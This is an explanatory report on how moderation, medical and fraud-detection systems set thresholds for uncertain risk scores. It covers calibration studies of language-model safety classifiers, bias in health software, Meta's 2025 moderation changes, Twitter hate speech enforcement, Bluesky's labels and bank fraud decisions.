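Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, measured both qualities in language models that decide whether to flag content as harmful. Hu took about 200 items from each of seven existing test sets, roughly 1,400 in all. The items include insults, immoral acts, attempts to trick chatbots and harmless requests that look dangerous, and about half are harmful. Every model had to either flag or not flag each item.

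Hu's calibration measure uses the probability that a model assigns to its own answer. If a model is 90% confident in a set of answers and 70% of them are correct, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 20 points. The table shows the calibration error of the six general-purpose models before and after temperature scaling.

| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | Error before | Error after |
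|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 9% | 0.125 | 0.038 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 0.169 | 0.037 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 26% | 0.194 | 0.051 |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 10% | 0.198 | 0.035 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 0.125 | 0.048 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 0.368 | 0.118 |

All six models were overconfident. Temperature scaling reduced their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but did not change which items they flagged. OLMo had one of the lowest calibration errors but missed more than half of the harmful items, including a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. Llama flagged almost everything, including a person's account of how hard and freeing it was to come out to their parents.

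Hu also tested what happens if a human reviews the half of the items a model is least confident about. Qwen2.5-32B's error rate fell from 14% on all items to 4% on the remaining half. OLMo's fell only from 32% to 25%, because it was confident in many of its mistakes. When Hu asked the models to rate their confidence from 1 to 10, the ratings were better calibrated than the internal probabilities for all six models, but worse at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones.

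These are fairly small models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, so their error rates are weak evidence about the best current systems. Hu also ran the newer gpt-5.4-mini, which flagged 10% of the harmless items and missed 19% of the harmful ones. Hu could not calculate its calibration error the same way because OpenAI does not disclose the necessary probabilities for that model. Four models built for moderation raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models did on average, but two of them missed 35% and 50% of the harmful items.

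Which model is best depends on how common harmful content is and how bad a miss is. Hu adds up the false alarms and the misses, weighting each miss by its cost relative to a false alarm. Applied to 1,000 posts, Hu's formula and error rates give these costs, where one false alarm costs 1:

| Harmful posts | Cost of a miss | Cheapest of the six models | Its cost | Flag nothing | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
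| 5% | 1 | OLMo-2-7B | 120 | 50 | 950 |
| 5% | 10 | Qwen2.5-32B | 220 | 500 | 950 |
| 50% | 1 | Qwen2.5-32B | 137 | 500 | 500 |
| 50% | 10 | Gemma-2-9B | 511 | 5,000 | 500 |

OLMo, the model that misses the most, does best of the models when harm is rare and a miss is no worse than a false alarm, but flagging nothing would do even better. In the last row, flagging everything narrowly beats the best model. A platform would probably see lower error rates than these, since several of the test sets contain deliberately difficult items, and it could also adjust the models' thresholds. Even so, a moderator should have to beat both of these simple policies before anyone relies on it.

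The results also depended on details that should not matter. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", the more common error switched between misses and false alarms in 4 of 12 tests. On one set of moral judgements, the share of immoral acts that OLMo missed fell from 80% to 2%, while its false alarm rate rose from 3% to 73%.

### Choosing a threshold for unreliable scores

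No repair is perfect, so organisations have to set thresholds for scores that are somewhat wrong. In *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, Rothblum and Yona (2022) worked out when organisations should adjust the threshold to allow for these errors. They proved that if the scores are perfectly calibrated, no other fixed threshold applied to everyone does better than the standard one.

They then supposed that a doctor knows how large the calibration error might be but not its direction. As before, the aim is to minimise the largest possible regret. Suppose the standard threshold is 5% and any score could be wrong by up to 7 points. The best threshold is then double the standard one minus the possible error, which is 10% minus 7%, or 3%, so the doctor should treat a patient with a score of 4%. If scores could be wrong by 10 points or more, she should treat everyone. This is because the true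 risk cannot be below zero, which limits how wasteful a treatment can be, but it could be much higher than the score.

The reverse happens near the top of the scale. A platform that bans advertisers at a score of 95% should raise its threshold to 97% if its scores could be wrong by 7 points.

Between these extremes, the standard threshold remains the best choice. If the possible error is smaller than both the threshold and the threshold's distance from 100%, overestimates and underestimates are equally dangerous. This holds for both the maximum and the expected calibration error. When the expected error is larger than a low threshold, though, the best threshold falls even more steeply. Errors in the middle range can still do harm. In the bank's example, the expected error of 3.6 points is below the 10% threshold, so the theorem doesn't justify changing the threshold, but the bank still wrongly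 leaves 200 payments alone and needs to repair the scores.

The result is most troubling for harms that are grave but unlikely. Suppose a school wants to investigate any message with more than a one-in-1,000 chance of being a real threat. If its scores could be wrong by 0.2 percentage points, even a message scored at zero could exceed that threshold, so under the rule the school would have to investigate every message. Few schools could do that, and few could show that their scores were any more accurate.

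Rothblum and Yona tested the adjustment on records of 2,159 patients with brain injuries, using a model that predicted death within six months. The adjustment helped when they trained the model on little data. With more data, assuming a large error made decisions worse, because the scores were better than assumed. The model was much less well calibrated for patients who had suffered a lack of oxygen. At some thresholds, using it for those patients was worse than treating all or none of them. A more cautious threshold effectively removed this harm.

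### Predicting the wrong thing

A forecast can be well calibrated but predict something other than the harm that matters. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The extra care was meant for people with complex health needs, but the software predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

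The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital. The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, for example, the average cost was $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

The score was badly biased as a forecast of health. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. This happened because about $1,801 a year less was spent on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and work, and to mistrust and discrimination within the health system.

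The software therefore left many sick patients below the threshold. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. The share of Black patients above it rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors could also enrol patients themselves, but they corrected only a small part of the bias.

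The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. When it worked with the researchers to predict a mixture of health and cost, the bias fell by 84% on one measure. In 2020 the US Congress asked a federal health agency to review the use of race and ethnicity in such software, according to *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*. Researchers have since worked on finding such errors earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a method for comparing the outcomes that software could predict, and tests it on this problem with records from only 1,024 patients.

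Content moderation has a similar difficulty, because the "true" answer is usually somebody's judgement. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) simulates panels that vote on whether to remove comments, then assesses the results using each demographic group's toxicity ratings. A score that accurately predicts one panel's votes may poorly predict what another group finds harmful.

### Errors hidden in an average

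Even if a system predicts the right kind of outcome, it can be well calibrated on average and still make large errors for particular groups. Suppose a bank estimates an 8% chance of fraud for each of 100 domestic and 100 foreign payments, and 2 of the domestic payments and 14 of the foreign ones turn out to be fraudulent. The overall rate is 8%, as forecast. But if the bank intervenes only when the estimated chance is at least 10%, it leaves all the foreign payments alone, even though 14% of them are fraudulent.

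Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, found this pattern in a model that detected toxic comments on news sites. The calibration error was 0.013 overall, but it ranged from 0.039 to 0.144 across eight groups of comments that each mentioned a particular identity, such as Muslim, Black or female. Each group had between 83 and 566 test comments, so chance inflates the group figures, especially the highest, which comes from the smallest group.

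Temperature scaling didn't help, because the model was already well calibrated on average and one adjustment for all comments can't correct errors in only some of them. Surana also tried giving rare groups more weight in training, which improved the ranking but made calibration worse within the groups. The share of harmless comments mentioning white people that scored above 90% rose from 0.5% to 10.4%. A site that automatically removed comments at that threshold would have deleted about twenty times as many of them by mistake.

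*DriftGuard* (2026) draws the practical conclusion that platforms should monitor particular groups and types of harm, as well as overall performance.

*Multicalibration* goes further and aims for accurate scores within many overlapping groups at once. Among 30-year-old customers in France with a score of 10%, for example, about 10% should turn out to be fraudsters, and the same should hold for other ages, countries and scores. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that Meta uses on hundreds of models. Engineers list the relevant characteristics, such as age and country, without defining the groups. The software searches for combinations where the scores are wrong, corrects those scores and searches again, since one correction can create errors elsewhere. It stops when corrections no longer improve predictions on data it set aside.

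In live tests, this method beat Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models. In a separate comparison of 120 models, it reduced expected calibration error for 86%. Some models got worse, which Tax and colleagues attribute mostly to engineers' mistakes in setting up the data. They don't say how many of the models moderate content.

Multicalibration covers only groups that the listed characteristics can describe. It also can't correct a bad choice of which outcome to predict. The hospital software's cost forecasts were already about equally accurate for Black and White patients, so making them more accurate would not have found the patients whose medical costs were low for how sick they were.

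### When harm becomes more or less common

Scores that were accurate at launch can become wrong if the harm becomes more or less common. Suppose 1% of payments are fraudulent when a bank calibrates its software, and a new gang then raises the rate to 3%. If fraudulent and honest payments otherwise look the same as before, the odds of fraud at every score roughly triple. A payment scored at 4% now has a true risk of about 11%, which is above the 10% threshold, but the bank still lets it through.

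A fall in prevalence causes the opposite error, making forecasts overstate the risk. About half of Hu's test items were harmful. If a platform calibrated a moderator on a similar mix and used it where only 5% of posts were harmful, a score of 90% would mean a true risk of about 32%, so most posts removed at that score would be harmless.

The correction is easy if the bank or platform knows the new prevalence, since it only has to adjust the odds. It is much harder if the harmful cases themselves change, for example when fraudsters learn what the software looks for. Tax and colleagues warn that their method can make predictions worse in that situation.

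### Forecasting how bad the harm will be

Severity is harder to calibrate than probability. An organisation can check a probability just by counting how often the harm happened, but to check a forecast of severity it also has to measure how bad each harm was, and there may be no agreed way to do that. A bank can add up stolen money, but Obermeyer and colleagues note that there is no single, precise way to measure a patient's health.

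Forecasts of how large a harm will be have fewer cases to learn from than forecasts of whether it will happen. If 1% of payments are fraudulent, 10,000 payments provide only 100 examples of how much a fraud costs. A few extreme cases can also dominate the average. Suppose 999 frauds cost £10 each and one costs £100,000. The average is about £110, but a random sample of 100 frauds has a 90% chance of missing the large one, and if it does, a forecast of £10 per fraud will look perfect.

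Many tools avoid the problem by reducing harm to a yes-or-no question. Tax and colleagues' method handles only such outcomes. One of the sources for Hu's test rated toxicity from 1 to 5. Hu changed ratings of 4 and 5 to "flag" and 1 and 2 to "do not flag", and dropped the 3s. That makes the test clearer, but it can't show whether a model can distinguish a rude comment from a dangerous one.

A system can instead limit its average loss directly, which doesn't require accurate scores. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) shows how to do this with past cases. Suppose a bank has 999 past payments and wants no more than 1% of future payments to be frauds that it lets through. It lowers its threshold for blocking payments until it would have missed at most nine frauds among the 999. The method then adds one in case the next payment is also a miss, which makes ten in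 1,000, or 1%.

The method also works for losses of different sizes, but it has to allow for the worst possible loss. Suppose a fraud can cost up to £10,000 and the bank wants to lose no more than £5 per payment on average. With 999 past payments, the bank would add £10,000 to its total past losses and divide by 1,000, which gives at least £10. Because this is over the £5 limit, the method would fall back on its most cautious setting and stop every payment. With 9,999 past payments, the bank would divide by 10,000 instead, so it could allow total past losses of up to £40,000. If there is no upper limit to how bad a harm can be, the guarantee doesn't apply.

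When the conditions hold, the method can be accurate. In a test on images of growths in the gut, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% limit on the average share of each growth that the software could miss. The software missed 9.87% on average.

The guarantee also assumes that new cases come from the same population as the old ones, so it can fail if fraud suddenly rises. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the guarantee holds only on average, over both the past data and the new case. A bank that keeps its overall miss rate below 1% could therefore still have a miss rate of 5% among elderly customers.

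Finally, the original method requires that losses never rise as the system becomes more cautious. Losses from misses meet this requirement, but the combined loss from misses and false alarms can rise, because a lower threshold produces more false alarms. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that without this condition the average loss can come arbitrarily close to the worst possible one. They suggested replacing the loss at each setting with the largest loss at that setting or any more cautious one, a workaround that *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) also analyses. The workaround is of little use when false alarms carry a large loss, because the most cautious setting stops every honest payment. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead shows that the average loss stays under control if adding or removing one past case barely changes the chosen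 threshold.

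## How do online platforms decide what to leave up?

A social network has to consider how likely a post is to break the rules, how serious the violation would be and how far the post will spread. Meta uses all three factors to decide which posts its reviewers see first. It can then remove a post, leave it up or choose something in between, such as showing it to fewer people.

According to Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020), software may remove a post without human review when it rates a violation of the rules as nearly certain. It puts less certain cases in a queue for human reviewers, who start with the most harmful posts instead of the oldest.

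Posts that users report join the same queue, so a report does not guarantee human review. Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023) says that some posts never get it. Meta told Axios that whether a post gets reviewed depends partly on how likely it is to pose a serious threat and how many people are likely to see it.

### Why severe categories get lower thresholds

Suppose a platform scores the burden of one human review as 1, and the harm from a wrongful removal as 5, a missed insult as 2 and a missed death threat as 50. Assume also that its reviewers are always right. A review is worthwhile when the probability of a violation, *p*, multiplied by the harm from missing it, is above 1. Automatic removal is better than a review when the expected harm from a wrongful removal, (1 − *p*) × 5, is below 1, which happens when *p* is above 80%.

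| | Possible insult | Possible death threat |
|---|---|---|
| Leave up | below 50% | below 2% |
| Send to a reviewer | 50% to 80% | 2% to 80% |
| Remove automatically | above 80% | above 80% |
| If there are no reviewers, remove automatically | above 71% | above 9% |

When a post might cause severe harm, a platform with enough reviewers lowers its threshold for human review but not for automatic removal. Without reviewers, it has to remove possible death threats once the estimated probability reaches 9%, and most of the posts it removes near that threshold will be harmless. Slow reviews have a similar effect, because a threat can do its damage while it waits in the queue.

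Wider reach also lowers the threshold for review. If ten times as many people will see an insult and the harm grows in proportion, a miss has a weight of 20 and the platform should review the post at a probability of 5%. But harm doesn't always grow in proportion to reach. A death threat may be just as frightening if only its target reads it.

### What Meta changed in January 2025

When Zuckerberg announced that Meta would remove less content, the company was taking down millions of posts, comments and other items a day. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that, excluding large spam attacks, one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes.

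Besides relying more on user reports for less severe violations, Meta made three changes to its software:

- It switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes while it worked on improving them.
- It gave other systems more information so that they would be more accurate.
- It raised the thresholds for removal, and in some cases required several layers of review first.

Only the last of these is deliberate non-intervention in the strict sense. When Meta switches off a detector, it may have no forecast for the posts the detector would have caught, so leaving them up is closer to failing to detect them.

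Meta made an exception for teenagers and continued to look for bullying and other less severe content and hide it from them. This fits the formula, since the same insult may do more harm to a 14-year-old than to an adult.

### Did Meta make fewer mistakes?

By the end of March 2025, Meta had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the reduction at more than 75%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the company's first global figures for precision, the share of removals that were correct, which was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By the middle of 2026, precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

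The company also removed much less content. It acted on 3.4 million items under its hateful-conduct policy in the first quarter of 2025, the lowest number since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Spam removals fell from 730 million in the previous quarter to 366 million.

Social Media Today, a trade publication, objects that a company that removes far less content will make fewer mistakes. Suppose a platform removes a million posts and 15% of the removals are wrong. If it stops making half of those removals, chosen at random, wrongful removals fall from 150,000 to about 75,000, even though its software is no better at identifying which posts break the rules.

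Precision avoids this problem because it is a share, not a count. But the improvement in precision is hard to measure. Meta's estimate for December 2024 implies a precision between 80% and 90%, so Facebook may have improved by as little as one percentage point or as much as 11. Precision also leaves out misses, so a platform that removed only one post all year would have a precision of 100% if that removal was correct.

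### Did users see more harmful content?

Meta estimates the prevalence of harmful content, meaning how often users see content that breaks its rules, by having reviewers label samples. In early 2025, the company found little change for most types of violation, but the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in March.

Violent and graphic content on Facebook increased much more:

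| Quarter | Prevalence | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
| Spring 2025 | rose again | The effort to reduce mistakes |
| Summer 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Mostly changes in how reviewers label the samples |
| Late 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| Spring 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

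The figure roughly tripled in a year and a half, but it is impossible to say how much of the increase came from the new thresholds. Meta accepts that its effort to reduce mistakes caused some of it. The other explanations are all plausible, and together they make the first and last rows hard to compare.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that the company would change its measurement again, using AI to help measure prevalence in its next reports. It also described a software bug that briefly more than doubled the number of false alarms in late 2025.

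Stable prevalence can also be misleading because Meta relaxed some of its rules. In January 2025 it revised its hateful conduct policy and how it enforced it. A post that the new rules allow no longer counts as a violation, however many people see it. Removals also fell partly because of the relaxed rules, so higher thresholds can't explain the whole drop to 3.4 million.

An average over all views also gives little weight to abuse that few people see. If a bully posts a cruel comment on a classmate's photo and only the two of them read it, the comment adds almost nothing to prevalence.

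### The case for the change and the case against it

Meta argues that its old system punished too many people who had done nothing wrong, and that it has corrected this without much increase in harmful content. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta wrongly removed fewer than one in every 1,000 items posted.

Some civil-liberties campaigners had wanted fewer automated removals. EFF, an American digital-rights group, welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging had caused many mistakes, and cited reports that some of those mistakes had led to heavy censorship of LGBTQ+ content. It hoped Meta would relax its restrictions evenly, not only for contentious topics in American politics.

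The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, was more critical of the changes. In *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* (April 2025), it said Meta had announced them hastily and had not disclosed how, if at all, it had checked their effects on human rights. The Board asked Meta to assess whether relying less on automatic detection would have uneven effects around the world, especially in countries at war or in another crisis.

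During the riots in Britain in the summer of 2024, Meta left up three posts that advocated violence against immigrants and Muslims. All three had appeared by the time Meta designated the country a high-risk location. Meta's Oversight Board ruled that the company should have removed them. The case shows that a post's severity can rise within days, while a threshold stays the same until somebody changes it. It doesn't show that Meta's new thresholds failed, because these mistakes happened before the January changes.

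The Oversight Board also told Meta to improve its enforcement of the bullying rules, especially those that apply only if users report the content themselves. Such a rule doesn't protect victims who are afraid to report or never see the post, and those who do report may not get a human review.

Meta's automatic detection of bullying fell by 12% in early 2025, and its detection of hateful conduct fell by 7%, according to Social Media Today, which noted that Meta had deliberately scaled back detectors with many false alarms. By the third quarter, the fall for bullying had reached 20%. Meta has made it easier for users in the European Union to flag illegal content (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta streamlines reporting options for EU users*), but this does not cover the many insults that are legal.

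Campaigners have tried to measure the harm from Meta's looser moderation. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025 (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment*). eNCA's *Threats to US lawmakers spiked after Meta eased moderation* (2026) reports a watchdog's finding that violent threats against members of Congress on Facebook rose steeply after the change. Meta denies that its new policies fuelled a rise in antisemitic content, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*.

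A rise after the change doesn't prove that the change caused it, since political anger may also have grown. The findings also don't necessarily contradict Meta's, because threats against a few hundred politicians could multiply without visibly affecting an average across everything Facebook's users see.

### Better AI instead of a different threshold

Meta has also been testing large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to make its enforcement more accurate. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports that in early tests the new systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers and cut the error rate by over 60%. Another system found 5,000 attempts a day to steal people's login details, none of which any review team had caught.

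These are Meta's own tests, in areas it chose to publicise. Scams and sexual solicitation may also be easier to recognise than bullying, where an insult between friends can look the same as an attack. But there is some evidence from normal use. Between late 2025 and spring 2026, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, and Meta credits language models with closing gaps in its enforcement.

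Meta also uses language models to screen out posts that people don't need to review. A model can remove a post from the review queue when it is highly confident that the post breaks no rule. This gives reviewers more time for the rest, but when the model is wrong, a post that breaks the rules stays up, and nobody will notice unless a user complains or Meta checks a sample.

Meta says it lets a new system take the lead only after it has consistently outperformed the existing ones in every test, and that people still make the final decision when users appeal against losing an account. Four months later, Constantin described users whose appeals often went to more AI, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's claim about appeals. Perhaps many appeals end before they reach a person.

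The new systems have not ended disagreement over what to leave up. Meta left up a fake video of a local politician in Britain, but the Oversight Board ruled in *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026) that the video contained hate speech against refugees and that Meta should remove it.

### How much hate speech did Twitter leave up?

Companies choose which figures to publish, so independent studies are valuable. One of the largest is *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, in which Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) examined Twitter (now X) shortly before Elon Musk bought it. They drew samples totalling 540,000 tweets from all 375 million public tweets and retweets from a single day in September 2022. Three native speakers judged each sampled tweet against Twitter's own rules on hate speech.

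About 0.29% of tweets were hateful. At that rate, a typical user would see one roughly every two days. Five months later, about 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Writers had deleted some of the other 20% themselves, so that figure overstates Twitter's efforts. Only 8.6% of the hateful tweets had disappeared because Twitter had suspended the account.

Twitter did act against other kinds of content. Scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than ordinary tweets, and adult content was 17 points more likely. The difference for hate speech was too small to distinguish reliably from zero. Twitter also didn't seem to prioritize hateful tweets by severity or reach. Those that called for violence were no more likely to disappear than other hateful tweets, and those that attracted more engagement (likes, replies and shares) were, if anything, less likely to.

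The study could have detected only large differences between hateful tweets, because such tweets are rare. Musk also took over Twitter during the five months, but Tonneau and colleagues mainly blame the earlier management. Its moderators stayed for about the first month and didn't promptly remove even the most obvious violent hate. The study also can't show whether Twitter's software had scored these tweets and left them up or had never detected them.

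### What more reviewers could achieve

Tonneau and colleagues tested publicly available software on the same tweets to find out whether Twitter could have done better. No threshold worked well for automatic removal, because a low one caught many harmless tweets and a high one missed most of the hate. Much of the difficulty came from tweets that were crude or insulting but did not attack a protected group, such as a religion or nationality. GPT-5.1, a language model from late 2025, caught most of the hate but also flagged many harmless tweets.

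The software was much better at ranking. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores, so reviewers could find many of them by starting at the top. The researchers simulated a system that did this. It ranked tweets by a *priority score*:

priority = hatefulness × log(1 + engagement)

Hatefulness is the software's score from 0 to 1, and engagement is the number of likes, replies and shares in the first ten minutes. The logarithm stops a few viral tweets from dominating the queue. Three invented tweets show how the formula works, using natural logarithms:

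| Tweet | Hatefulness | Engagement | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 200 | 2.12 |
| B | 0.90 | 2 | 0.99 |
| C | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

Reviewers see tweet A first, although it is the least likely to be hateful. Tweet C is the most likely, but its priority is zero because nobody has reacted to it, so reviewers reach it last, if at all. About two-thirds of the hateful tweets had no early engagement. The formula leaves them up because they seem to have almost no audience. That is reasonable if nobody reads them, but not if the target of a slur reads it without reacting.

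In the simulation, each reviewer checked 100 tweets an hour and three reviewers checked every tweet, so one reviewer working eight hours accounted for about 267 decisions a day. With the number of moderators that the company reported in 2023, this system would have prevented only 24.5% of engagement with hate speech, on average across six languages. The reductions were meaningful in English, French and German, but there were almost none in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese.

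Hiring enough reviewers to prevent 80% of the engagement with hateful tweets in English would have cost about $66 million, or 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue. At the assumed wage of $20 an hour, that pays for roughly 1,100 reviewers working eight hours every day of the year. Doing the same in all of the study's eight languages would have cost 7.9% of revenue. Finding 80% of the hateful tweets themselves, including those nobody had reacted to, would have cost about twice as much again.

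Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate speech persists because of how platforms spend their money, and that detection is good enough. Their assumptions about the cost of review are deliberately pessimistic, since they assume more than one reviewer per post and many platforms use only one. Other assumptions are optimistic. The simulated reviewers make no mistakes and act before anyone else sees the tweet. The simulation also ranks tweets by the same ten minutes of engagement it uses to measure the harm prevented, so it in effect has advance information about which tweets will spread. A real platform would have to predict this, or wait and let some of the harm happen.

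The staffing figures also date from after the mass layoffs that followed the takeover. Twitter probably had more moderators in September 2022, so 24.5% may be too low for the day of the study, but the timing less easily explains the large differences between languages.

### How Bluesky labels posts and lets users choose

Bluesky, a social network with about 40 million users, separates the judgement about a post from the decision to hide it. Its moderators and software attach public labels to posts, such as "rude" or "graphic media". By default, Bluesky hides a labelled post, covers it with a warning or shows it with a badge, depending on the label. Users can change these defaults, so one person can hide rude posts while another reads them. Bluesky also removes some posts for everyone.

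Bluesky's moderation labels are public, which allowed Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) to study 10.6 million of them from 2025 in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*. They measured how long Bluesky took to label each post and checked about 111 posts per label to see whether they agreed that the posts were harmful.

| Label | Default | Median delay | Researchers agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
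| Porn | Hide | 5.5 seconds | 100% |
| Graphic media | Warn | 4.9 seconds | 80% |
| Self-harm | Warn | 10.2 seconds | 92% |
| Threat | Hide | 10.8 days | 89% |
| Intolerant | Warn | 13.0 days | 67% |
| Rude | Hide | 8.4 days | 51% |

The delays depend mainly on whether software can recognise the harm. Software can label a pornographic picture within seconds, but people apply the labels for threats, intolerance and rudeness, so a threat typically goes unlabelled for more than ten days. Bluesky is faster when it removes a post completely, taking a median of 8.5 hours. Posts wishing death on political leaders are common among these removals.

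The delay limits what users' settings can do. Someone who chooses to hide rude posts will still see them until Bluesky adds the label, and by then most of the conversation is probably over. Users also can't choose how certain Bluesky must be before it applies a label. And a filter protects only the person who uses it, so if the target of a threat hides the post, everyone else can still read it.

Agreement on rude posts may be low partly because the researchers judged them without seeing the conversation. Almost all of these posts were replies, and Bluesky's moderators may have seen the whole conversation.

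### What Bluesky misses

Singh and colleagues also examined 1,000 random posts and judged 27 to be unsafe. Bluesky had labelled only 6 of the 27, with no false alarms. With only 27 unsafe posts to go on, the true share that Bluesky catches could be anywhere from about 10% to 40%, but even at 40% it would miss most harmful posts.

Some of the misses came from Bluesky's thresholds. Its software takes image scores from an outside company and applies a fixed rule to each one. For example, it labels a picture as self-harm only when the score is at least 0.96. The researchers found 36 unlabelled harmful image posts that closely resembled labelled ones, and ran them through a published version of Bluesky's rules. In 22 cases, the relevant score was at least 0.55 but below the threshold. In the other 14, the picture scored highly in a category that the rules ignored.

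The platform missed the first group because it deliberately didn't act on scores below the threshold, so a lower threshold would have caught them. Catching the second group would have required a new rule. A threshold of 0.96 looks surprisingly high for self-harm, since a false alarm only puts a warning over the picture and so does fairly little harm. However, the scores may not be calibrated, in which case 0.96 doesn't mean a 96% probability.

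Newer AI models could catch more. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested several models that judged posts after reading Bluesky's policies. On the 1,000 random posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 caught 67% of the harmful ones, or about 18 of 27, and 55% of the posts it flagged were harmful. When the models had only a short description of each label, they flagged far more posts than people did. Giving them the full rules cut this roughly in half.

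Per 1,000 posts, Gemini would catch about 12 more harmful ones than Bluesky, which labeled 6 correctly, but it would also raise about 15 more false alarms. By the formula, this is worthwhile if a miss is more than 1.25 times as bad as a false alarm. Many people would reject that ratio on a network that deletes whatever it flags. It is easier to accept on Bluesky, where a mislabeled post usually stays up and readers can choose to see it.

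## When do payment and advertising systems let suspected fraud through?

A bank knows exactly how much money a fraudulent payment would take, whereas a social network has to guess how much harm an insult does. The bank can therefore set a different threshold for every sum.

### Why larger payments need lower thresholds

Suppose that wrongly blocking a good payment costs £4 on average, through calls to the helpline, lost sales and customers who switch to another card. If the bank lets a fraud through, the whole sum goes to the thief. Two payments arrive:

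- The first is for £5 and has a 20% risk of fraud. Letting it through costs 20% of £5, or £1, on average. Blocking it costs 80% of £4, or £3.20. The bank should let it through.
- The second is for £5,000 and has a 2% risk of fraud. Letting it through costs £100 on average, and blocking it costs £3.92. The bank should block it.

So the bank blocks the payment that is ten times less likely to be fraudulent. The middle column shows the bank's threshold, which the earlier formula gives as 4 / (4 + the size of the payment in pounds).

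| Payment | Threshold if a false alarm costs £4 | Threshold if it costs £4 plus 2% of the payment |
|---|---|---|
| £5 | 44% | 45% |
| £50 | 7.4% | 9.1% |
| £500 | 0.8% | 2.7% |
| £5,000 | 0.08% | 2.04% |

In the right-hand column, the cost of a false alarm rises with the size of the payment. This is probably more realistic, since a customer whose £5,000 payment fails may lose the car she was buying. If the cost includes even 2% of the payment, the threshold for £5,000 rises from 0.08% to just over 2%, and the bank should let the second payment through after all. The case for blocking large payments at very low risks therefore depends on how much the cost of a false alarm rises with the payment, which banks find hard to measure.

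A threshold of 0.08% is also difficult to use because, as with the school's one-in-1,000 threshold, few scores are accurate enough.

### False declines and extra checks

When a bank or shop refuses an honest payment, the payments industry calls this false alarm a *false decline*. Nobody knows exactly how many there are. A customer whose card is refused may use another one, and the first bank never learns that the payment was honest. Many widely quoted totals come from companies that sell fraud software and have a reason to make the problem look large.

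Wedge, Kanter and colleagues (2018), in *Solving the False Positives Problem in Fraud Prediction*, tested a new model on about 1.85 million card transactions from a large bank. The model compared each payment with the past behaviour of the same card. It produced 54% fewer false alarms than the bank's existing system, a reduction the researchers valued at €190,000. The data come from only one bank, but they suggest that many false declines result from weak forecasts and that the bank could avoid them without tolerating more fraud.

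Banks can also ask for more evidence. In a *step-up check*, the customer has to prove who she is, for example with a fingerprint or a code sent to her phone. Suppose that a check on a £50 payment costs 40p per honest customer, mostly because some people give up, and that it stops nine frauds in ten. If blocking an honest payment still costs £4, the cheapest choices are:

| Risk of fraud | Cheapest choice |
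|---|---|
| Below 0.9% | Let the payment through |
| 0.9% to 42% | Ask for proof of identity |
| Above 42% | Block the payment |

Without the check, the bank would let through payments with a fraud risk below 7.4% and block the rest. With the check, the bank questions some customers it would otherwise have left alone, but it stops blocking customers whose risk is between 7.4% and 42%, most of whom are honest.

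These checks appear to reduce fraud. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank reported in 2024 that card fraud rates were about ten times higher when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where the law may not require a check. Some of that gap probably exists because international payments are riskier anyway.

A step-up check establishes who is paying, so it does little against a scam in which the real customer believes a fraudster's story and wants the payment to go through.

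### Europe's exemption for low-risk payments

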